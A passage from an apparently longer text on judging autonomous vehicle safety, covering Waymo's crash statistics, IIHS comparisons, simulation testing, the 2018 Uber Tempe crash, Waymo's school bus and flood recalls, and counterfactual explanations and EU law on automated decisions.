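NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before launch. The required mileage rises as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303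 million miles.

A fleet with no deaths is the easiest case to assess. To estimate a death rate to within 20 percent, an assessor needs about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the 2013 rate. Waymo's fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in 16 months and 8.8 billion in 42 years.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages and numbers of avoided crashes.

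| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three is a small number, so chance could have affected it a lot. If Waymo's true average over this distance were 8.77 serious crashes, it would have three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time, and if the average were 0.62, it would have three or more only 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing both averages by the human figure of 58 gives a 95% interval of 1 to 15 percent of the human rate, or a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent. Even at 15 percent, the human figure would have to be 6.6 times too high to explain the whole difference.

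Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown until it obtains the report. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90 percent, with an interval of 77 to 96 percent.

Results for single cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. For each city, dividing 3 by the number of serious crashes expected from human drivers gives the highest crash rate, as a multiple of the human rate, that is consistent with zero crashes.

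| City | Expected serious crashes | Chance of none at the human rate | Upper limit, relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10.1 | less than 0.01% | 30% |
| Austin | 3.6 | 3% | 84% |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 15% | 158% |

The zero count in Los Angeles is strong evidence, but the one in Atlanta is weaker because an average human driver would have had a 15 percent chance of the same result.

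### What the deaths can show

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles is a poor benchmark for deaths in Waymo's 271 million, because it rests on a national rate that covers rural highways, lorries and motorcycles. That rate also counts people killed, while Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, provides a better comparison. In and around four of Waymo's cities, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million.

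Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless Waymo cars up to the end of 2024, when the fleet had driven 50 million miles. At the human rate, the fleet would have had an expected 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, with about a one in three chance of having none. The absence of fatal crashes is therefore very weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

For the longer record, Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes and says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful test. Fatal crashes belong to the serious category, so the comparison could include anywhere from none to about three. The 95% upper limit would be 1.1 per 100 million miles with none and 2.9 with three. The human rate of 2.2 falls between these limits, so the fatal crashes alone cannot show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

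Serious crashes are roughly ten times as common as fatal ones, so it takes less time to collect enough of them to draw a conclusion. Using them as evidence about deaths assumes that a serious crash is no more likely to be fatal when it involves a Waymo than when it involves a human driver. The assumption is plausible for cars that keep to the speed limit, but three crashes are far too few to test it.

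### Which crashes count

In the United States, companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules. Since 2021, a federal instruction called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which automated driving was on within 30 seconds of impact. Until June 2025, this included any physical contact, however slight. The order now has damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers, who must generally tell the police about an injury or about damage above a set amount. That amount is $1,000 in California and Texas, and was $300 in Arizona during the IIHS study. By federal estimates, people fail to report about 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of those that injure someone.

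A comparison of raw totals would therefore make driverless cars look far too dangerous. To avoid this, Waymo concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, and raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes missing from the record. Without that correction, human drivers would be expected to have about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo did not correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons than they should.

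Both sides of the comparison leave out freeways, because Waymo has driven few miles on them. None of these cities gets much snow. The record is therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars would be at 65 miles per hour on a freeway or in a Denver winter.

The average human driver record includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects in its title that this standard is too low. Waymo answers that the average shows how its cars change the present level of danger, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Even if dangerous drivers accounted for half the expected serious crashes but few of the miles, Waymo's 3 crashes would compare with 29, a reduction of 90 percent (interval 70 to 98 percent). In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by the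 reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the company's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers of the newest vehicles.

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes they analysed. Fewer people are hurt as a result, which benefits the public but does not show better driving. Waymo answers this objection well by pointing out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

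Waymo and the IIHS both count every crash, whoever caused it, so a taxi that is hit while waiting at a red light counts against Waymo. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, but they had to rely on the companies' own accounts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read such accounts and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. The records showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these. Such accounts may also mislead human readers, so counting every crash is the safer method.

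Waymo's staff designed the comparison and wrote the main papers behind it, which journals have peer-reviewed. The company must by law report the crashes, and anyone can download the list. The mileage is harder to check, but Waymo would have to overstate it several times over to create a difference this large. Waymo is less careful in its publicity than in its tables. In September 2026, it called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. Without the correction for unreported crashes, that number would be about 513.

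### Independent comparisons

Teoh and colleagues took a different approach to under-reporting. They read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 percent. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06 (interval 60 to 75). The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

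The results differed between cities. Crashes were 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin they were 3 percent higher, though that figure is based on two crashes.

Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the IIHS and Waymo figures for human injury crashes agree closely once both are corrected for unreported injuries. In San Francisco, the corrected IIHS figure is 1.87 per million miles and Waymo's is 6.71. The IIHS used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, and crashes are more frequent in dense districts. With the IIHS figure, Waymo's reduction would be 64 percent instead of 90. The 64 percent is probably too low, because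 the wider region includes many quieter roads, but the 90 percent depends heavily on Waymo's weighting.

The IIHS study is not fully independent of Waymo. It uses the company's mileage data, and two of its three authors had earlier helped write a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. But it shows that the result holds when crashes are selected in a different way.

Jang compared the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This method doesn't need mileage data, so it can include companies that do not publish theirs. Turns across another vehicle's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car was behind about 12 times for every 100 times it was in front,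 whereas human drivers are in each position equally often.

You can't tell how often a fleet crashes from its mix of crash types, because a driver who has every type of crash twice as often as average still has the average mix. But Jang's results fit Waymo's, which show 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 97 percent fewer with no other vehicle involved. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48 percent and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. One possible reason is that the taxis brake when the driver behind does not expect it, but Jang looked for signs of this in how the cars were moving before impact and found none.

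Jang also measured the effect of empty cars. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the more severe driverless crashes and in 66 percent of comparable crashes with human drivers. When Jang left out the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap.

None of this evidence applies to other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes they considered worth reporting for Cruise, which stopped its driverless service in 2023, but they could not calculate a crash rate because they had no mileage data. US law does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive.

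### New software and an old record

Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of its software, and any one version has driven few miles in any one city. Insurers face the same difficulty when setting a price. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Jang describes each release as a sudden change in the risk being insured, whereas a population of human drivers changes gradually. A new release has no record, and an update can introduce a fault that earlier versions did not have, as happened with Waymo's cars and stopped school buses.

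Waymo answers that it tests every release against set criteria before putting it on the road, and that the crash record is a check on this process. If many releases have passed the tests and then driven well, the next one to pass will probably drive well too. This argument is reasonable, but the record might be good because the engineers seldom produce a bad release, in which case it is weak evidence that the tests would stop one. An assessor should ask how many releases the tests have rejected and whether they catch deliberately planted faults.

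Recent miles are better evidence about recent software. Waymo's figures to March 2026 imply 3 serious crashes and 156 injury crashes in 220.6 million miles. Subtracting these from the June totals leaves no serious crashes and about 27 injury crashes in the following 50.7 million miles. Human drivers would have had 8 serious crashes and 161 injury crashes over the same distance. The subtraction is approximate, since Waymo may have revised earlier entries. By the rule of three, the serious-crash rate in that quarter was below 38 percent of the human rate, though the quarter may include several software releases.

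Monitoring can then show whether a new release is worse, but rarer harms take longer to detect. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week and usually have about 3 injury crashes in that distance, while human drivers would have 15. If the whole fleet received a release that drove no better than an average person, the company would probably know within a week. If the release only doubled the usual injury-crash rate, the company would need about a month to be reasonably sure. Serious crashes normally happen about once per 90 million miles, so confirming that their rate had doubled would take nearly five years. A company can reduce the harm by giving a new release to a few cars first, but it then takes longer to collect enough miles to judge the release.

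Outsiders are less able to do this. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current data system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues had to remove duplicates from 1,692 federal records to identify 977 separate incidents, and some accounts were completely redacted. They want companies to report monthly mileage for each location, and the regulator to mark one main record per crash.

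### Reaching rare events sooner

A developer cannot wait five years to find out whether a software release is dangerous, so it stages dangerous situations. In a scenario test, a dummy moves out from behind a van on a closed track, or a simulated car cuts in sharply, and the tester records whether the taxi avoids a crash.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that an outside body could run. One resembles a driving-licence test, with set exercises, such as following another car, at several levels of difficulty. The exercises include ordinary driving because, according to a study the paper cites, more than 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The other test estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic, using importance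 sampling to make dangerous events more frequent.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the taxi crashes in one of every 100 such cases (the numbers are invented). It then has one crash of this kind per 10 million miles. To estimate the rate to within 20 percent, the tester needs 96 crashes, or 960 million simulated miles. The tester instead makes dangerous cut-ins 1,000 times as frequent, so that one happens every 100 miles, and counts each crash as one-thousandth of a crash. The 96 crashes now take only 960,000 miles, and the estimated rate is still correct on average. In general,

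$$\text{crash rate} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

where *n* is the number of simulated miles, *c* is 1 if mile *i* contains a crash and 0 if not, *p* is how likely the events of that mile are in real traffic and *q* is how likely they are in the altered simulation.

The saving depends on knowing *p*. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the simulator assumes, the estimate will be a third of the true value, however many miles the tester runs. The simulated drivers must also react like real ones. If they always brake when the taxi swerves, the simulator will miss crashes that would happen on a street. It will also miss any hazard that nobody put into it, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

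Waymo has used simulation to study its software's effect on deaths, because its cars have not yet driven enough miles to measure it directly. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The study suggests that the software would prevent many of the deaths human drivers cause. It cannot be used to estimate deaths that only an automated car would cause, because every case began with a human crash.

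A tester can check a simulator by having it predict something the fleet has already measured, such as how often other cars run into the back of a taxi. There is little reason to trust the simulator on rarer events if it gets this wrong. Even a correct prediction only checks how the simulated drivers follow a taxi, not how they behave when a child runs into the road.

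## Finding the cause of a failure and checking the repair

A crash record shows how often a fleet fails, but engineers need to know what caused a failure before they can prevent another. They save the logs before newer data overwrites them and reconstruct what happened moment by moment. They then replay the recording with one factor changed to see whether the outcome changes, and name a cause. After repairing the fault, they test whether the repair has created new problems and keep checking whether the original fault returns.

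### What the logs recorded in Tempe

The fatal Uber crash of 2018 is still the best-documented example of using logs to find the cause of a failure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected a woman pushing her bicycle across the road.

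| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Staying still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Staying still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
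| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the software relabelled her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

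Other evidence corrected the impressions given by the video and by the operator in the driver's seat. A police officer who drove the same car to the site at night could see a stand-in for the woman from 637 feet away, although in the video she becomes visible only two seconds before impact. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes. A streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her phone throughout the trip.

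The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing causes. An engineer repairing the software would instead start from the discarded positions. Both answers are correct, because investigators choose a cause partly based on what they want to change.

### Changing one factor at a time

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of what a single change would have done. When the software predicted the collision, the car had about 22 metres left. If it had started braking at once, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because its existing settings limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph.

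If the software had instead kept the old braking limits but predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first labelled her a bicycle, the car would have had about 48 metres left and needed about 42 to stop. By this estimate, correcting the prediction would have prevented the crash, while correcting only the braking would have made it less severe.

Uber's system switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving, so Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with that braking on. It ran 20 versions, varying the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

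Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through the September 2018 version of its software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the new version would have recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the new version would have avoided the crash, but it does not show which change was responsible, because Uber had changed the prediction, the braking and other parts at the same time.

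Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent needless hard braking, so removing it could have brought that problem back. Engineers shortened the pause in steps, checking for false alarms, before removing it. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so the result is weak evidence about them at the speed of the crash.

### Why the taxis drove past school buses

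Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on while the signals were still active. Waymo gave its explanation that December in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software already had features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

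A good way to check this explanation would be to replay recorded stops on four versions of the software. Suppose engineers replay 1,000 stops and count how often the car drives on too early (the numbers are invented).

| | Old predictions | New predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Priority-vehicle feature off | 2 | 2 |
| Priority-vehicle feature on | 2 | 20 |

Eighteen of the 20 errors occur only when the new predictions and the old feature are both present, so changing either would prevent them. The other two must have a different cause, and no change to the predictions or the feature would remove them. However, as in the NAVSIM simulation, the recorded bus and children would not react to a car that moved differently from the real one.

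Waymo's filing contains no such comparison, and it does not explain why the new predictions made a waiting car appear to be in the way or state whether a trained network makes those predictions. The engineers could repair the behaviour without explaining the whole system because they had found a point where they could interrupt that behaviour. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way for other vehicles over staying still for a signalling school bus.

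The filing does not mention any correction to the predictions themselves. If Waymo left them unchanged, the software may still wrongly calculate that a car is blocking someone, and act on that error when no school bus is involved. An assessor should ask Waymo what else uses those predictions.

### Testing the hotfix

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October a company safety committee ordered a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that had all already been updated. The company knew of 12 police or school citations linked to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

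Waymo writes that the hotfix passed validation but does not describe the tests. Those tests would need to include situations in which the old feature was useful. A car that now stays stopped for a school bus might block an ambulance coming up behind it, or wait indefinitely behind a parked bus with a broken stop arm. The update also changed the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways, so engineers would have to test each change separately to know which ones helped.

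An error-free test also has to be long enough. By the rule of three, if a car wrongly passes one bus in 1,000 (another invented figure), testers need about 3,000 error-free encounters to show that the rate has fallen at all, and about 30,000 to show that it has fallen to a tenth of that. Testers can replay that many stored encounters in a few days, but only for situations that the fleet has already met.

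The gradual rollout made another check possible. For 12 days, cars with and without the hotfix drove in the same cities during the same school term. Comparing these two groups would have been fairer than comparing September with December, because the weather, traffic and fleet size had all changed between those months.

To make such comparisons, investigators need to know which software each car was running. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the version involved in every incident and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also requested video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after, synchronised with the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for others. If these did not make the car's behaviour clear, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision.

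### Other causes of the same behaviour

NHTSA had opened its investigation in October after an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, close to children getting off. Waymo told ConsumerAffairs (*How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*) that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. If so, the fault lay in what the sensors could detect, whereas the fault in the recall lay in which action the software selected.

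Some of the incidents may also have happened before the August release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases in the city's schools since May, when the new prediction method was not yet in use.

The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by late November. District officials said at least five came after the hotfix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of the cars in those later incidents may not have received the hotfix yet, which their software versions would show.

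The incident of 12 January 2026 is harder to dismiss because it happened eight weeks after the rollout ended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At 7:55 on a clear morning in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

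If the car moved because of the assistant's wrong answer, the hotfix could not have prevented it. The hotfix instructed the software to keep the car stopped for a signalling bus, but the answer implied that the bus was not signalling. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. To do so, investigators need to know what the assistant could see on the screen, how long the assistant had to answer, why the software asked for help, and whether it could have kept the car stopped when its camera images contradicted the reply.

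The same visible behaviour therefore has three possible causes: a wrong calculation that the car is in the way, a poor view of the signals, and a wrong answer from a person. Each needs its own repair and its own test. Grouping incidents by what a witness saw, or by place, can hide these differences. NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January. NHTSA's published account describes a child running out from behind a double-parked SUV and receiving minor injuries, and does not mention a school bus.

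### Did the repair work?

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents came after the repair date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

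NHTSA's finding shows that the repair did not end the problem, but the repair may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The period after the repair was much longer, and the fleet's weekly mileage was growing from about 2 million to more than 4 million. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the hotfix was complete and 60 in the 35 school weeks after it (again, these figures are invented). If the fleet drove 2 million miles a week before and an average of 3 million after, the rate fell from 2.2 incidents per million miles to 0.6. The repair would then have prevented about three-quarters of the incidents expected at the earlier rate, even though most of the recorded incidents came after it.

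Waymo's statement is stronger evidence than it may seem. The 12 citations in its recall filing came within about seven weeks. At that rate, Waymo would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026, and chance could not plausibly explain receiving none.

However, the number of citations can fall for reasons unrelated to the software. A police force may stop issuing them while federal agencies investigate, or Waymo may route its cars away from school buses. A car can also pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, as in the first case that Waymo's monitoring recorded. The best measure would be the share of encounters with a signalling bus in which the car drove on too early, calculated for each software version. Bus cameras would provide an independent check.

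NHTSA and Waymo could both be right if most of the later incidents happened between November and March and further changes then stopped them. In that case, the hotfix that Waymo presented in December as the remedy was not enough, and separate evidence is needed that the later changes worked.

Waymo's chief safety officer had made a stronger claim for the hotfix, saying in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for buses. That may be true, since five human drivers passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January. But outperforming human drivers is a low standard for a manoeuvre that the law forbids, and nobody can check the claim without knowing how many buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered.

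### Restricting the cars before the repair is ready

Before a company knows why its cars fail, it can reduce the danger by keeping them away from the conditions in which they fail. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. The incident of 12 January happened during the morning hours, so at least one car was still driving then.

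Waymo had reasons to refuse the district's request. It had reported no collisions with children at the buses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and some of its passengers would have travelled in ordinary cars instead. But the request covered only about eight hours of each school day, and the company could have lifted the restriction once it had good test results.

Waymo restricted its cars first in two other cases in 2026. On 20 April, an empty taxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, in San Antonio according to Transport Topics. Waymo writes in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. So the detector worked, and the fault was in how the car responded.

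On the same day, Waymo used weather-based restrictions and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles, although it had no final repair. On 11 May, NHTSA accepted the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) but required Waymo to amend its filing to describe the remedy. Until it had a final repair, the cars' safety on such roads depended on Waymo predicting where floods would occur.

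The other case involved freeway construction zones. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirms that the restriction was in place while the remedy was being developed.

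In the amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. To address both causes, Waymo changed the software so that it is better at recognising construction zones, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. It also changed its operations so that remote assistants can do more to help a car that has entered a zone.

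Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates on 29 June. The filing lists these changes but gives no test results, and the measures Waymo took in April had not prevented the seven incidents in May. Before accepting the return to freeways, an assessor should ask how many construction zones the new software has handled correctly, and whether they included both signed ramp closures and lanes marked only by cones.

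## Assigning responsibility for an opaque model's errors

Someone harmed by a model's error may want a reason for it, a court may want proof that a company was careless or sold a defective product, and a regulator may want evidence that the model is safe enough to stay in use. Each needs different information, so a better explanation of the model may not satisfy all three, though people often hope it will.

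### A reason, a proof and a safety record

Suppose a payment office uses satellites to check 10,000 farmers' claims, of which 200 are false (the numbers are invented). Its model flags 180 of the false claims and 98 honest ones, and the office refuses them all. The model is right about 98.8 percent of the claims, yet more than a third of the 278 refused farmers are honest. To appeal with relevant evidence, an honest farmer needs to know what the office believes about the field and why, which neither figure shows.

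A regulator can act on the same counts without an explanation for any single refusal. For example, it can order the office to inspect each flagged field before refusing the claim.

A court deciding whether a carmaker must compensate an injured pedestrian has to establish what the car did, what a safe car would have done and whether the difference caused the injury. In the Tempe crash, the logs and some braking calculations were enough to establish much of this, although nobody explained why the network kept changing its label for the woman. If the claimant alleges that the company was careless, its test reports and internal messages may matter more than anything inside the network. An explanation of why the network made a particular decision can strengthen the case, but a claimant may win without one.

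| Who asks | Question | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | Why did this happen to me, and how can I challenge it? | The data used, how the model used them and what would have changed the result |
| Court | Did a defect or carelessness cause this harm? | Logs, test results, design decisions and a comparison with a safe alternative |
| Regulator | Is the model safe enough to stay in use? | Error rates for each condition and version, incident reports and tests |

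The EU criteria for trustworthy AI that Beuthan and colleagues applied to the diabetes tool make a similar distinction under "accountability", listing outsiders' ability to audit a system separately from individuals' ability to contest its decisions.

Regulators also differ in when they ask for evidence. According to the National Academies, the US aviation regulator generally gets involved early in a safety system's development, while the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, more often does so near the end. The National Academies want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents.

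### What would have changed the decision

Satellite checks on farmers are already routine in Europe. Ireland's agriculture department monitors 1.3 million parcels this way and sent almost 1,500 notifications in one week, according to Agriland's *Nearly 1,500 AMS notifications issued to farmers* (2026). The Irish Farmers Journal's *AMS notifications begin issuing for land use queries* (2026) describes two kinds of notification. One is sent when the system identifies a different crop from the one the farmer declared, and the other when it finds no evidence of farming. A farmer who disagrees with either conclusion will want to know what led to it.

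A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2017, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, as a way to explain a decision without describing the model's internal workings. If *x* is the farmer's data and *f* the model, the task is to find the nearest alternative *x*′ that the model would accept:

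$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') = \text{accepted}$$

Here *d* measures how far apart the two sets of data are.

The linear crop model from the first section labels a field as wheat if it was greener in May than in August. A farmer has grown wheat, but a dry spring left it thin, with a greenness of 0.50 in May. After the harvest, the farmer sowed clover to protect the soil, so greenness in August was 0.56. The model labels the field as maize, and the office refuses the claim. Either of two changes alone would have made the model label the field as wheat: a greenness slightly above 0.56 in May or slightly below 0.50 in August.

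| Change | May | August | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less green in August | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.060 |
| Greener in May | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.060 |
| Half of each | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.042 |

The smallest change depends on how the office measures distance. The mixed change is smallest in straight-line distance, but all three changes are equal if the office adds up the changes to each input, as are infinitely many mixtures in between. A real crop model with ten colour bands and forty image dates has 400 inputs, so the office has far more changes to choose from.

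The three explanations are not equally useful. "Your field would have passed if it had been less green in August" helps the farmer identify the clover as the cause, and the farmer could then settle the matter with a dated photo of the wheat harvest. "Your field would have passed if it had been greener in May" is just as true, but the farmer cannot grow thicker wheat after the fact. The mixed change is the smallest by one measure but probably the hardest to act on.

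Some changes are never possible. If the model also uses altitude, the most similar field it would accept might be the same field 200 metres lower. Developers can exclude such changes by holding altitude fixed, which makes sense if the farmer wants advice for next year. But it would be a mistake if the farmer wants to appeal. Altitude is no reason to deny that a crop is wheat, so leaving it out of the explanation would hide the best argument against the refusal.

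Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual explanation by entering the changed data, which is a clear advantage over a ranking of inputs. But the explanation can change when the office retrains the model, as attributions do, and it doesn't show whether the model is right about wheat.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union endorsed something close to this method in case C-203/22, which its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data Dun & Bradstreet used and how, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It suggested that the company could state how far different data would have changed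 the result.

The ruling also requires a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied". This seems to require a faithful explanation, so a plausible account of why people are usually refused credit should not be enough. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot simply exclude trade secrets from the customer's right of access.

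This right already exists, because the court was interpreting the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers personal data and decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. A farm that is a company generally has no such right, and an office may argue that an official made the decision. Poland's agriculture ministry makes a similar argument about its satellite system, which farmers say has mistaken buckwheat for beets. The ministry says the system is not the direct basis for penalties, according to Tridge's *System AMS mistook buckwheat for beets and a tree for rapeseed* (2025). Even if an official signs the decision, the right may still apply, because the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

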